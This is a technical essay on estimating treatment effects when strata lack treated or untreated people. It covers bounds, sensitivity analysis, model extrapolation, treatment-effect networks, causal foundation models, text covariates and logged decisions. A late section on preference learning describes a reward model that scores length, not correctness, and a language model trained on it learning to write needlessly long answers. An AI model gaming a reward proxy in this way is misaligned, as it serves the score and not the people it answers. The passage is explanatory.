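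Among the 246 people, 38 of the 145 treated and 40 of the 101 untreated died. E[Y^1] is therefore between 38/246 and 139/246, and E[Y^0] is between 40/246 and 185/246. The average effect could be anything from −0.598 to +0.402.

For an outcome between 0 and 1, this range is always exactly 1 wide, because everybody is missing one of their two potential outcomes. It also always includes zero, because the data are consistent with each person's missing outcome being equal to their recorded one, in which case the treatment affects nobody.

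Exchangeability rules out that possibility here. If the treatment affected nobody, treated and untreated people in the same stratum would die at the same rate, but among people with V = 0 and W = 1 the rates are 20% and 44%. Assuming exchangeability reduces the width of the bounds from 100 percentage points to 6. The bounds are therefore narrow mostly because of an assumption we can't test with the records.

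### Strata that are nearly empty

Strata with only a few untreated people are also a problem, because those people get extreme weights. In *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, Susmann, McClean and Díaz treat such strata as if they were empty.

The analyst chooses a threshold c. For people with a score of 1 − c or more, the method disregards the few untreated records and allows the untreated risk to be anything from 0 to 1. For people with a score of c or less, it does the same with the treated risk. The bounds are

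lower = ψ − Pr(e(L) ≥ 1 − c)
upper = ψ + Pr(e(L) ≤ c),

where ψ is the average effect calculated with every disregarded risk set to zero. With c = 0.1, the 246-person table has ψ = −0.103, 6.1% of people at or above 0.9 and nobody at or below 0.1, which gives the same range as before.

Raising the threshold c disregards more people, which widens the range, but it also keeps the estimate from depending on records with large weights. If scores close to 0 are as common as any others, the width of the range is proportional to c, while the random error is roughly proportional to 1/√(nc), where n is the number of records. Ignoring constants, the two are equal when c = n^(−1/3), which is 0.1 for a thousand records and 0.01 for a million.

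The best achievable interval shrinks at the same rate, so halving its width takes eight times as many records. Halving the width for an ordinary average takes only four times as many, but the ordinary weighted estimate has infinite variance with these scores.

An analyst who tried many thresholds and reported the narrowest interval would be overconfident. Susmann and colleagues correct for this by widening all the intervals a little, so that they hold simultaneously. With 162 combinations of settings, the multiplier on the standard error rose from the usual 1.96 to about 2.1.

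They tested the method on simulated data in which a tenth of the people had scores very close to 0 or 1 and the true effect was +0.227. They compared it with a standard method that combines an outcome model with inverse probability weights. Each row of the table summarises 5,000 datasets. An interval that covers every possible effect has a width of 2.

| Records | Average width, bounds | Average width, standard | Effect detected, bounds | Effect detected, standard |
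| :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 34% | 51% |
| 250 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 77% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 98% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 100% | 57% |

The standard method did better with 100 records, but its average interval became wider as the sample grew, because a larger sample is more likely to include someone with a very large weight. With 1,000 records, the median interval widths were similar for the two methods, at 0.20 and 0.19. The simulations did not include truncating the largest weights, which many analysts would have done, accepting some bias.

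### Right heart catheterisation

The bounds are most useful when few people have extreme scores. Susmann and colleagues found this in records of 5,735 patients at five American medical centres, 2,184 of whom had right heart catheterisation within 24 hours of admission. In this procedure, doctors thread a thin tube into the heart to take measurements. The records contain 72 covariates and show whether each patient was alive 30 days after admission.

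The standard method's 95% interval for the effect on survival ran from −1 to +1, which covers every possible value. The interval from the bounds was −0.10 to −0.03. If exchangeability holds, catheterisation lowered the 30-day survival rate by 3 to 10 percentage points.

Crump and colleagues used the same data to estimate the effect among patients with scores between 0.1 and 0.9, and other researchers published an overlap-weighted estimate. Both estimates lie within the bounds, although they apply to narrower groups of patients.

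If doctors chose the procedure for patients who looked especially ill in ways the 72 covariates don't capture, all these estimates would make it appear more harmful than it is.

In two of the paper's five other datasets, the standard interval also ran from −1 to +1 while the bounds excluded zero. One was from STAR, a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. Random assignment should keep the true scores well away from 0 and 1, so the extreme scores probably come from fitting a model to rare categories of pupil. Merging those categories might have made the standard method usable too. In a study of whether legislators replied to emails, only 7% of the records counted as treated, and the bounds ran from −0.34 to +0.40, which made them of little use.

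### When exchangeability fails too

An analyst can ask how much hidden confounding it would take to undo the conclusion from the 246 people. Suppose that in each of the three usable strata the treated people were healthier to begin with, so that their risk under either treatment would be lower than the untreated people's by an amount d. Standardisation then overestimates the treated people's risk without treatment by d and underestimates the untreated people's risk with treatment by d. Both errors make the treatment look better than it is, and they affect 231 of the 246 people. After correction, the upper end of the range is

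−0.103 + (231/246) × d,

which reaches zero when d is 0.11. A hidden difference of 11 percentage points would therefore leave the direction of the effect unknown, even with unlimited data. By comparison, the empty stratum can't change the direction at all.

Cui and Li propose a more general analysis in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness*. The analyst picks a factor Λ and a small share δ, and assumes that hidden causes multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Λ for all but a share δ of the people in each treatment group. With Λ = 2, someone whose records suggest a 50% chance of treatment may really have had any chance from 33% to 67%. The remaining people may have had any chance, including 0% or 100%.

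In the earlier smoking example, the odds of a transplant were 1 to 1 overall, but 4 to 1 for non-smokers and 1 to 4 for smokers, so Λ would have to be at least 4 to allow for smoking. Cui and Li calculate the range of possible overlap-weighted effects for many values of Λ and δ. They don't try to bound the average effect in the whole population, because they want a method that also works for unbounded outcomes.

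They also point out that unmeasured causes can hide a violation of positivity. If doctors never gave smokers heart transplants and nobody recorded smoking, every recorded stratum could still contain both treated and untreated patients.

### Extrapolating with a model

An analyst who wants a single estimate for the 246 people has to choose a value of x. One common assumption is that the effects of V and W on the untreated risk add up. Among untreated people, the risk is 36.0% when both covariates are 1. It is 6.3 points higher when only W is 0, and 8.0 points higher when only V is 0. Adding both differences gives

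36.0 + 6.3 + 8.0 = 50.3%

for people with V = 0 and W = 0. With x = 0.503, the average effect is −0.134. A linear regression fitted to the untreated people makes the same prediction if it includes V and W but not their product. The table shows what happens under other assumptions.

| Assumption about the 15 people | x | Average effect |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| None would die without treatment | 0 | −0.103 |
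| Treatment does nothing for them | 0.467 | −0.132 |
| Effects of V and W on untreated risk add up | 0.503 | −0.134 |
| The same effects add up on the log-odds scale | 0.506 | −0.134 |
| Treatment helps them as much as it helps the other 231 on average | 0.607 | −0.140 |
| V and W combine as they do among treated people | 0.945 | −0.161 |
| All would die without treatment | 1 | −0.164 |

The two additive models agree almost perfectly, but both assume that V and W don't interact, so their agreement isn't evidence for that assumption. The assumption can be checked against the records of treated people, and it fits them poorly. Adding the differences for treated people predicts a risk of 2.5% when V and W are both 0, which is less than one death among the 15 treated people in that stratum, but seven of them died. If the assumption were true, chance would produce a discrepancy this large only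 about one time in 40.

Interaction among treated people doesn't prove interaction among untreated people. But if the untreated risk exceeds the additive prediction by as much as the treated risk does, x is 0.945 instead of 0.503.

The choice of model makes little difference here because the stratum is small. But in the altered transplant records, the average effect was 0.4 − 0.6x, so changing x from 0.503 to 0.945 would change the effect from +0.10 to −0.17. A hospital would conclude that transplants kill more patients than they save if it relied on the first model, and the opposite if it relied on the second.

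Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, explains why more data of the same kind can't settle such a disagreement. A statistical test can show that a model is wrong where there are records, but if the model is wrong only where there are none, the failure is "inherently not detectable".

Zivich and colleagues describe a model's restrictions as outside information that the analyst adds to the data. In later work that Susmann and colleagues summarise, Zivich and others separate these two sources by using a statistical model for people with counterparts and a mathematical model, based on outside knowledge, for everyone else.

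A simple way to add outside knowledge is to narrow the limits of 0 and 1. If doctors who have seen similar people go untreated believe that between 30% and 70% of these people would die without treatment, the average effect for the 246 people is between −0.146 and −0.122. If they are sure only that treatment does these people no harm on average, x is at least 0.467 and the effect is between −0.164 and −0.132. For the transplants, the average effect is below zero if more than two-thirds of critical patients would die without a new heart. Other doctors can dispute such a statement directly, which is harder to do with an assumption implicit in a regression.

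### Smooth curves and polynomials

With a continuous covariate, outcomes among people just outside the gap give some indication of outcomes inside it. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 1, with all values equally common, and doctors treat everyone above 0.8. Below that, the risk without treatment rises in a straight line from 10% to 42%. Extending the line gives an untreated risk of 50% at severity 1 and an average of 46% for the most severe fifth of patients.

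Manski shows that assuming a curve without jumps is not enough to justify extrapolation. That assumption implies that patients just above a severity of 0.8 resemble those just below, but it doesn't limit how quickly the risk can change as severity increases. A limit on the slope bounds that change. If the risk can change by at most one percentage point for each 0.01 of severity, the average risk in the top fifth must be between 32% and 52%. E[Y^0] for the whole population then has a range of 4 points, compared with 20 if the risk in the top fifth could be anything.

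Susmann and colleagues credit Khan, Saveski and Ugander with deriving bounds of this kind in 2024. The data can show that a proposed limit is too strict, for example if the curve is steeper than the limit allows somewhere below 0.8, but not that the limit holds above 0.8.

*What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, by Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues, gives a general condition for when assumptions are enough to identify the average effect. The analyst first specifies every distribution of covariates and outcomes, and every way of assigning treatment, that they consider possible. The average effect is identified if and only if no two of these possibilities would produce the same records but different average outcomes under a treatment. An assumption therefore works only if it rules out at least one possibility in every such pair.

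One assumption that passes this test is that the average outcomes are polynomials in the covariates. It identifies the average effect even in a clinic that treats everybody above a cutoff and nobody below it, because a polynomial's values on any interval determine its values everywhere else. According to the paper, before this result researchers could identify the average effect in such clinics only by assuming that the average outcomes were linear in the covariates.

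An identified effect can still be hard to estimate. A fifth-degree polynomial can stay within half a percentage point of the straight line above for every severity up to 0.8, yet differ from it by 31 points at a severity of 1. Distinguishing the two curves would take a very large sample. In the paper's finite-sample guarantee, the number of records grows at least with the fourth power of the precision, so halving the error takes at least 16 times as many records.

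### Borrowing from other treatments

One can also use the same people's responses to other treatments. Rafieian, in *A Matrix Completion Solution to the Problem of Ignoring the Ignorability Assumption*, proposes this for digital platforms, where an algorithm often assigns discounts or notifications deterministically. The platform knows what information the algorithm used, so exchangeability is plausible, but positivity fails for many users.

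Rafieian arranges the effects in a table with one row per user and one column per treatment. Cells are blank where the algorithm did not assign treatment at random. The method fills them by assuming that the table has low rank, which means that a few patterns of response account for all the effects.

With a single pattern, every row is a multiple of every other row. If a discount raises spending by $2 for one user and $3 for another, and a notification raises it by $4 for the first user, the notification must raise it by $6 for the second. In Rafieian's simulations, the method recovered the true average effects even when users with unusually large or small effects were more likely to have blanks, whereas conventional methods were biased. But the method can't fill a row that is completely blank.

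An analyst can test the assumption by hiding some of the known effects and checking whether the method predicts them. Accurate predictions support the assumption but don't prove it. The algorithm may have left certain cells blank because those users respond to that treatment in a way that can't be inferred from the effects of other treatments.

### A different route through the causal diagram

An analyst can sometimes avoid the empty stratum by using a different formula. *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference* (Hwang, Choe and colleagues, 2024) shows that different formulas for the same effect can require different forms of positivity. For instance, if either of two covariates would be enough to remove confounding, and stratifying on one leaves empty strata, the analyst may be able to stratify on the other.

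Judea Pearl's front-door formula can work even when treatment never varies within any stratum of the confounder. It requires a variable M that transmits the whole effect of treatment:

A → M → Y.

In an invented example, doctors give a drug to all 500 critical patients and to none of the 500 noncritical patients. The drug prevents deaths only by controlling blood pressure. Blood pressure is under control in 80% of the patients who take the drug and in 20% of those who don't.

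| Patients | Risk of death, pressure controlled | Risk of death, pressure not controlled |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Critical, all treated | 30% | 50% |
| Others, all untreated | 10% | 20% |

In the raw records, 34% of treated patients and 18% of untreated patients die, so the drug looks dangerous. The front-door formula first finds the effect of blood pressure by averaging over the two equally large groups, which gives a risk of 20% with controlled pressure and 35% without. It then combines these risks according to how often the drug controls blood pressure:

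- everybody treated: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 35% = 23%
- nobody treated: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 35% = 32%

The drug lowers the risk by 9 percentage points. The calculation never compares treated and untreated patients of the same severity, but it requires patients with and without controlled blood pressure in both treatment groups. Hwang and colleagues derive this requirement, a weaker form of positivity that the analyst can check by counting these patients.

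The formula also assumes that severity affects blood pressure only through the drug. We can't test that with these records, because every critical patient took the drug and nobody else did. If critical patients' blood pressure is harder to control, the answer is wrong.

*Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) suggests using the front-door formula only in the strata where positivity fails and ordinary standardisation elsewhere. The analyst then has to find every such stratum, which is difficult with many covariates.

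Some form of positivity is still necessary if the analyst assumes nothing beyond a causal diagram. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) proves that, without positivity, no effect is identifiable when the diagram has a path of arrows from treatment to outcome. Researchers know various sufficient conditions, but *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) describes finding the necessary ones as an open problem.

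### Collecting the missing records

According to Manski, when two models fit the existing data equally well, researchers can choose between them only by judging which is more plausible or by collecting new data where the models' predictions differ.

A small amount of new data can greatly reduce the uncertainty. If doctors left 50 randomly chosen people with V = 0 and W = 0 untreated, researchers could estimate x to within about 14 percentage points. Because this stratum makes up only 6.1% of the population, the remaining uncertainty about x would change the average effect by less than one point in either direction. For the transplants, data on 50 untreated critical patients would replace a 60-point range with an estimate accurate to within about 8 points.

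Whether doctors could ethically do this depends on why the stratum is empty. If they treat everybody in it out of habit, a small randomised trial may be reasonable. If they have good evidence that people die without the treatment, they can't withhold it, but that evidence may already narrow the possible values of x.

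## Can a learned model infer effects where a treatment was never seen?

An analyst could also train a machine-learning model on the incomplete records and use it to predict the missing death rate. Such models often predict well for new patients, but analysts usually test them on records that have the same gap. Those tests can't show how accurate the predictions are in the empty stratum.

### Why test accuracy cannot reveal the error

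In the altered transplant records, all 12 critical patients received heart transplants. Suppose two models predict the risk of death from severity and treatment, and both match the recorded rates exactly: 25% for non-critical patients with or without a transplant, and 67% for critical patients with one. For critical patients without a transplant, the first model predicts a risk of 10% and the second predicts 90%. The average effect is 0.4 − 0.6x, where x is this unrecorded risk, so transplants raise the average risk of death by 34 percentage points under the first model and lower it by 14 under the second.

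Analysts normally choose between models by setting some records aside, training on the rest and comparing the predictions on the records they set aside. Here the comparison is a tie, because those records come from the same hospital and include no untreated critical patients either. The two models are the two worlds of the earlier proof in another form. The average error on test records is

Σ Pr(A = a, L = l) × (average error for records with A = a and L = l),

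where the sum runs over every combination of treatment and stratum. An empty combination has a weight of zero, so a model can predict anything there without affecting its test score. But the average effect weights the same prediction by Pr(L = l), the stratum's whole share of the population, which is 60% for critical patients.

This mismatch also matters when a stratum is only nearly empty. Suppose that one critical patient in 100 goes without a transplant, and that the true risk for critical patients without one is 2/3, but a model predicts 1/6. Untreated critical patients make up only 0.6% of the test records, so the mistake raises the model's mean squared error only from about 0.208 to 0.210, but it shifts the estimated average effect by 30 percentage points.

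*Learning Representations for Counterfactual Inference* (2016) notes that cross-validation, the standard way of tuning a model on repeated splits of the data, cannot be used for this purpose because real data contain no samples of the counterfactual outcome. Records from another hospital could show which of the two models is wrong, if that hospital sometimes leaves critical patients untreated and its patients are otherwise similar.

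### The model's design fills the gap

A model still returns a number for the empty stratum, and that number depends on how the model is built. In the earlier example, doctors treat everyone with a severity above 0.8, and the untreated risk rises in a straight line from 10% at severity 0 to 42% at 0.8. A linear model extends the line and predicts an average untreated risk of 46% for the most severe fifth. A decision tree whose last branch covers severities from 0.7 upwards predicts 40%, the average among the untreated patients in that branch. A model that returns to the overall average when far from any data predicts something closer to 26%. All three can fit the records below 0.8 closely.

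Small settings matter too. The random forest that Zivich and colleagues fitted to their 246 people worked with at least ten people in each final branch, or leaf, but a minimum of five could lead to division by zero in the stratum with 15 treated people and nobody untreated. (Their text describes the zero as the probability of treatment, but in their table the untreated people are the ones missing.)

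A likely explanation is that forests usually grow each tree on a random resample of the records, which leaves out about a third of the people. A typical resample contains only nine or ten of the stratum's 15 people. If a leaf needs ten different people, about half the trees can't give the stratum its own leaf. They pool it with another stratum that has some untreated people, so the forest's average estimate stays above zero. If a leaf needs only five, nearly every tree can give the stratum its own leaf, which contains only treated people.

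The usable estimate therefore came from using untreated people who differ from this stratum in V or W. Testing how well each forest predicts treatment would not help the analyst choose the leaf size. If doctors always treat this stratum, the forest that predicts a treatment probability of 1 is more accurate, but it also makes the weighting formula fail.

### Networks built to estimate treatment effects

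*Estimating individual treatment effect* (Shalit, Johansson and Sontag, 2016) proposed a neural network for this kind of problem, and later researchers have often built on it. The network's first layers turn a person's covariates into a set of numbers called a representation. Two "heads" predict the outcome from it, one with treatment and one without. Each person's record trains the shared layers and only the head that matches whether that person was treated.

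In the altered transplant records, the untreated head would not be trained on any critical patients, so its predictions for them would depend on the network's starting values, the training settings and what it had learned from non-critical patients.

Shalit and colleagues tried to make the heads more reliable by adding a penalty that pushes the treated and untreated groups towards similar distributions in the representation. They call the version with the penalty CFR and the version without it TARNet. The penalty comes from a bound that they proved on the mean squared error of the predicted effects:

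error ≤ 2 × (error on treated records + error on untreated records + B × distance − 2σ²).

The two errors on the right concern recorded outcomes. The distance measures how much the two groups differ in the representation, σ² is variation in outcomes that no model could predict, and B depends on how abruptly outcomes can change as the representation changes. Shalit and colleagues explain that they needed the distance term because the error on counterfactual outcomes can't be estimated from the data. They describe that error as the one a model would make in a "topsy-turvy" world where doctors reversed all their decisions.

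The bound assumes positivity and a representation that keeps different patients distinct. In the altered records, which are an extreme case, all the untreated patients are non-critical, while three-quarters of the treated ones are critical. The network can make the two groups look identical only by giving critical and non-critical patients the same representation. It then predicts the raw death rates, 9/16 with a transplant and 1/4 without, and an effect of +31 points that is entirely due to confounding by severity. *Nonparametric Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) argues more generally that balancing the groups can discard information and bring back the selection bias that the original covariates had controlled. If the network keeps the patients distinct but places them very close together, B grows instead, so the bound doesn't improve.

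Shalit and colleagues tested their method with poor overlap. They used covariates from 747 children in an American study of home visits and simulated the outcomes so that the true effects were known. They then removed untreated children, preferring those who most resembled the treated ones. CFR kept its advantage over TARNet as the groups became more different. This is useful evidence about sparse data, but the simulation also determined how outcomes behaved in the sparse regions, and a hospital can't be sure that its patients' outcomes would behave the same way.

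Their other test used LaLonde's job-training data. They trained on the experiment's participants and the survey men together, but could score predictions only on the experiment's participants, because only they had a randomised comparison group. For new participants, CFR's error in the average effect on the treated was 0.08 or 0.09, depending on the distance measure, compared with 0.11 for TARNet and 0.08 for ordinary logistic regression.

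### Models that decline to answer

A model can instead flag people for whom it lacks comparable data. *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (2020) extends TARNet, CFR and other networks to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to a lack of relevant data. The measure is how much predictions vary among versions of a network that all fit the records. Excluding people whose predictions were highly uncertain gave more accurate results than excluding people with extreme propensity scores.

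This can work better partly because a propensity score near 1 does not always make prediction hard. If the covariate that determines treatment has little effect on the outcome, untreated people from other strata can still be informative. But the uncertainty measure also depends on the model's design. The two additive models for the 246 people gave matching estimates for the empty stratum only because they shared an assumption. Predictions from a set of networks with the same architecture can agree for a similar reason.

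*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) proposes a simpler rule for a system that advises doctors. The system makes no recommendation for patients whose propensity scores fall outside chosen limits, and its users should describe these patients. The paper argues that doctors rarely need advice about such patients because they consistently give them the same treatment. That is reasonable if the consistency reflects good evidence, but if it reflects habit, these are the patients a hospital most needs to learn about. The system is still right to leave that question to other research.

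### Models pretrained on simulated worlds

A newer kind of model does most of its learning before it receives the analyst's data. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) describe the training process in *Causal Foundation Models*. Developers generate an artificial world with random causes and equations, produce a table of observational records from it, and use the same equations to calculate what would have happened under each treatment. The network receives only the table and learns to predict the calculated outcomes. Developers repeat this for a huge number of artificial worlds and then fix the network's settings. An analyst can then give the model a new table and get an estimate within seconds or minutes, with no further training.

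These models approximate Bayesian inference. The artificial worlds act as the prior, which is the set of assumptions in place before the model receives any records. The records make some worlds more plausible than others, and the estimate averages over those that remain plausible.

From this we can work out what an ideal model of this kind would do with an empty stratum. Suppose the artificial worlds make every value of x equally likely, whatever the other death rates are. The altered transplant records then rule out no value of x, even if the hospital has billions of patients. The model's average for x is 0.5, so it estimates that transplants raise the risk of death by 10 points, with a 95% interval from −18.5 to +38.5. If treatments in the artificial worlds usually have small effects, the model will put x close to the treated risk of 67%. The estimated effect will then be near zero and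 the interval much narrower, even though the hospital's records are the same.

*Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) proves a general version of this. When the data don't identify an effect, the model's answer converges to its prior restricted to the data-generating processes that could have produced the observed data. An interval that accurately represents the uncertainty can therefore stay wide even with unlimited data, and its centre depends on the prior the developers chose.

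The main models differ in the worlds they are trained on. *CausalPFN* introduced a model trained only on worlds that satisfy exchangeability. Stith and colleagues report that its developers proved that the model's average prediction converges to the truth, as the number of records grows, if and only if the effect is identifiable given the worlds in the prior. The theory assumes positivity in almost all of those worlds, so it gives no guarantee for a hospital whose rules leave a stratum empty.

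Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, deliberately included worlds where the effect is not identifiable, so that the model's estimates would be more uncertain in such cases. In their simulated case studies the estimates were more uncertain, though they were also slightly too uncertain when the effect was identifiable. The effect was unidentifiable in those case studies because some variables were unrecorded, so they don't show how the model performs on an empty stratum.

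*Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), which introduces CausalFM, criticises this mixture because it can produce biased estimates and uninformative distributions. It recommends that the analyst settle identification first and then choose a model trained for that setting. That is sound advice when the analyst can settle identification. But when an effect isn't identified, a wide distribution is more useful than a precise number, provided that users don't report only its centre.

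### How well have they been tested?

Stith and colleagues compared the three models on a benchmark based on LaLonde's job-training data, using two survey comparison groups. The table shows the error in the average effect as a fraction of the true effect.

| Method | Current Population Survey | Panel Study of Income Dynamics |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| CausalPFN | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Do-PFN | 0.88 | 0.89 |
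| CausalFM | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Separate outcome models for treated and untreated | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.15 | 0.08 |

CausalPFN took a median of 18 seconds, compared with 30 minutes to tune and fit the separate outcome models. Do-PFN and CausalFM shrank the estimated effect almost to zero on both datasets.

The benchmark is less informative about gaps in the data than it may seem, because its "true" effects come from a model that its creators fitted to the trainees and survey men to simulate outcomes. *Fragility in Average Treatment Effect on the Treated under Limited Covariate Support* divided the Panel Study version of LaLonde's data into 42 cells by age and education, and 11 of them contained no trainees. For an older, well-educated survey man, the "true" outcome with training is therefore the model's extrapolation, and a method that scores well there has matched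 that extrapolation.

Other evaluations avoid gaps. Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, built simulations from two medical datasets after removing every stratum that lacked treated or untreated patients. In the breast cancer data, this step seems to have removed about 600 patients, a fifth of those with complete follow-up. Even without the gaps, CausalPFN's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 76% of the time in one scenario with 200 patients. Intervals from inverse probability weighting with logistic regression contained it 95% of the time, but were about 50% wider. Stith and colleagues note that it is unclear whether these tests included CausalPFN's calibration step, which adjusts its intervals.

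Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, obtained better results by using pretrained models for a narrower task. TabPFN, a general-purpose model for tables, predicted the propensity scores and outcomes, and a standard formula combined them into an estimate of the effect. In their harder synthetic setting, where positivity held by design, the bias with 5,000 records was below 2%, compared with 8–10% for combinations of conventional methods. In a second set of simulations with 44 scenarios, they estimated the average effect in the whole population only in the 35 with full overlap.

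They also found that a model can make a gap appear where there is none. When TabPFN was given 200 records in the simple setting and made predictions for those same records, its 95% intervals covered the true effect only 66% of the time. It seems to have memorised who was treated, which pushes propensity scores towards 0 and 1. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, where each person's prediction comes from a model that wasn't given their record. This removes false gaps caused by memorisation, but it can't fill a real one, because the other records have the same gap.

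Whether the artificial worlds used in pretraining satisfy positivity affects what a model learns. *Causal Foundation Models with Continuous Treatments* (2026) introduces a model for treatments such as doses. When its developers stopped enforcing positivity during training, the error rose from 5.58 to 6.97 in one test but only from 1.45 to 1.48 in another. Training on worlds with good overlap therefore seems to help the model learn, but it doesn't expose the model to cases in which it should report that the data can't determine the effect.

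CausalPFN and Do-PFN both produce distributions, so *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) overstates the problem when it claims that existing models give only a point estimate and can't flag unidentifiable effects. It remains to be shown that those distributions widen where the data can't identify the effect. A direct test would be to delete all the untreated records from one stratum of a simulated dataset and check whether the interval expands to cover the possible effects.

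### When the covariate is a document

Adjusting for text makes strata that lack one of the treatments much more common. A doctor's note may mention confusion, a refusal of oxygen or family circumstances that no coded field contains, so adjusting for the note can make exchangeability more plausible. But no two notes are the same, so if every distinct note defined a stratum, each stratum would contain one patient and therefore only one treatment.

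A language model can group similar notes, but it can also find many weak clues to who was treated. These clues add up until treatment is almost perfectly predictable, as D'Amour and colleagues argue for long lists of covariates. A note may also reveal the treatment directly, as when an intensive-care note records that the patient has already been given antibiotics. If antibiotics are the treatment under study, overlap fails because untreated patients have no such notes.

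*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) distinguishes this from a structural violation. Treatment may depend on a few facts in the note, and patients who share them may receive either treatment. Positivity then holds for those facts, even though the full text seems to separate the groups. In the paper's simulation, one hidden variable determined the chance of treatment, and the two groups overlapped well on it. When Zhang and Cai instead used many sparse proxies for that variable, the estimated propensity scores moved towards 0 and 1.

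The CATR method gives each word in a note a weight. It trains the weights to predict treatment and outcome from the weighted text, to rely on few words, and to make the errors in the two predictions statistically independent. Dependent errors suggest that the method has dropped a necessary word.

Zhang and Cai state that independent errors don't prove that the remaining words are enough. For example, suppose an omitted confounder and the remaining variation in the outcome both follow normal distributions, and the confounder has the same spread but a different average among treated and untreated patients. A model that predicts the outcome separately in each group absorbs the difference in averages. The leftover errors then have the same distribution in both groups, so the check passes even though the estimated effect is still confounded.

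They tested CATR on notes about patients with sepsis, simulating treatments and outcomes so that they knew the true effect. The table compares it with three other text-based methods over 200 simulations. "Clipped" scores are those below 0.03 or above 0.97, which they moved to the nearer limit. The last three columns show how often a 95% interval contained the true effect.

| Method | Scores clipped | Weighting | Outcome model | Both combined |
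| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| DragonNet | 28.9% | 35.5% | 16.5% | 85.0% |
| CausalBERT | 31.0% | 48.5% | 13.5% | 87.5% |
| DIVA | 1.5% | 56.5% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| CATR | 10.7% | 76.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |

CATR did best with weighting and with the combined method. The outcome-model results are a reason for caution about learned models in general, because the 95% intervals contained the true value at most 16.5% of the time. Zhang and Cai think this is probably because an outcome model extrapolates to patients with few counterparts and its output can't show that it has done so, which makes the intervals far too narrow.

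A later analysis used real treatments and outcomes for patients with sepsis. With notes and coded fields together, 24% of the scores needed clipping without CATR, and none did with it. With CATR, the weighted estimate of the effect fell from 0.744 to 0.019. The true effect is unknown, so better overlap does not prove that the new estimate is more accurate.

With the coded fields alone, 8% of the scores needed clipping. Adding information cannot make treatment less predictable in the population, so the combined model should not have better overlap than the coded fields alone. Part of the improvement may come from the simpler model's errors, but part may come from CATR ignoring some of what the coded fields reveal about treatment. Ignoring that information is harmless only if it doesn't affect the outcome. In another of Zhang and Cai's simulations, where confounding was spread through the whole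 document, CATR had more bias than a model that used all the words.

### Learning from logged decisions

When software chooses the treatments, its owner can prevent empty strata in advance. Suppose an online shop's algorithm decides which customers get a discount. Its log records the data it had on each customer (L), whether it offered the discount (A) and whether the customer bought something (Y). The shop wants to estimate how a different rule would perform without running it, which is called off-policy evaluation.

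The usual calculation is a form of inverse probability weighting. Write p(A | L) for the probability with which the old algorithm chose the action in the log, and q(A | L) for the probability under the new rule. The estimated purchase rate under the new rule is the average over the log of

q(A | L) ÷ p(A | L) × Y.

If the algorithm used only the information in L and the shop logged the probabilities, exchangeability holds by design and nobody has to estimate a propensity score. According to Shalit and colleagues, this is how learning from logged decisions differs from learning from ordinary observational data, where the process that chose the treatment is unknown.

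Positivity fails if an algorithm offers every new customer a discount. We then can't learn from the log how many would have bought at full price, however many customers it includes or however sophisticated our model of it is.

The shop can fix this by letting the algorithm follow its preference 90% of the time and choose between the two actions by a fair coin toss the other 10%. For every customer, the preferred action then has a 95% chance and the other action a 5% chance, so no weight can exceed 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20.

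If the shop logs 10,000 decisions and the new rule always does the opposite of what the old algorithm preferred, about 500 records are usable, each with a weight of 20. With a purchase rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if all 10,000 records were usable with a weight of 1. Collecting more records would reduce this error. The experiment also loses about 20 purchases if the less-preferred action lowers the purchase rate by four points among the 500 customers who receive it.

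The guarantee weakens as the number of options or decisions grows. If the same 10% is spread over 100 possible products, each product is guaranteed only a 0.1% chance of being chosen, and weights can reach 1,000. If the algorithm makes ten two-way decisions in a row for the same customer, the weight for a whole sequence can reach 20^10, or about ten trillion. Evaluating long sequences therefore requires more randomisation, a new rule that stays close to the old one, or assumptions about how the decisions interact.

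The same problem arises when a classifier can decline to answer, and an auditor may want to know how accurate it would have been on the cases it declined. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) shows that this accuracy is unidentifiable if the classifier always declines certain kinds of case. It suggests that auditors could require vendors to supply a version with at least a fixed, nonzero chance of answering every case.

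### What people prefer, and what they were shown

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns from human choices between pairs of responses and then scores new ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a problem of causal inference. A reward model has to predict how people would judge prompts and responses they have not seen. The obstacles they list include confounding by users' characteristics and causal misidentification, in which the model rewards a feature that merely accompanies what people want. They recommend intervening deliberately in data collection to address the limits of observational preference data.

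If a stratum is empty, developers can't tell from the existing data whether a model has learned the wrong cause. Suppose every correct answer in a dataset is long, every wrong answer is short, and people always choose the correct one. A reward model that scores length and one that scores correctness would both predict every choice perfectly, including choices set aside for testing. They would score short correct answers and long wrong ones differently, but the dataset contains neither. A language model trained to maximise the length-based score would learn to write needlessly long answers.

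More comparisons of the same kind would not separate the effect of correctness from the effect of length, but a few hundred pairs with a short correct answer and a long wrong one would. Developers can write such pairs, which is usually much easier than leaving a critical patient untreated.

When users write their own prompts, some groups may never ask about some topics. If programmers ask all the coding questions and prefer brief answers, the data don't show what beginners would want from an answer about code. Showing both groups the same coding answers would provide the missing comparison.

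### Language models as causal analysts

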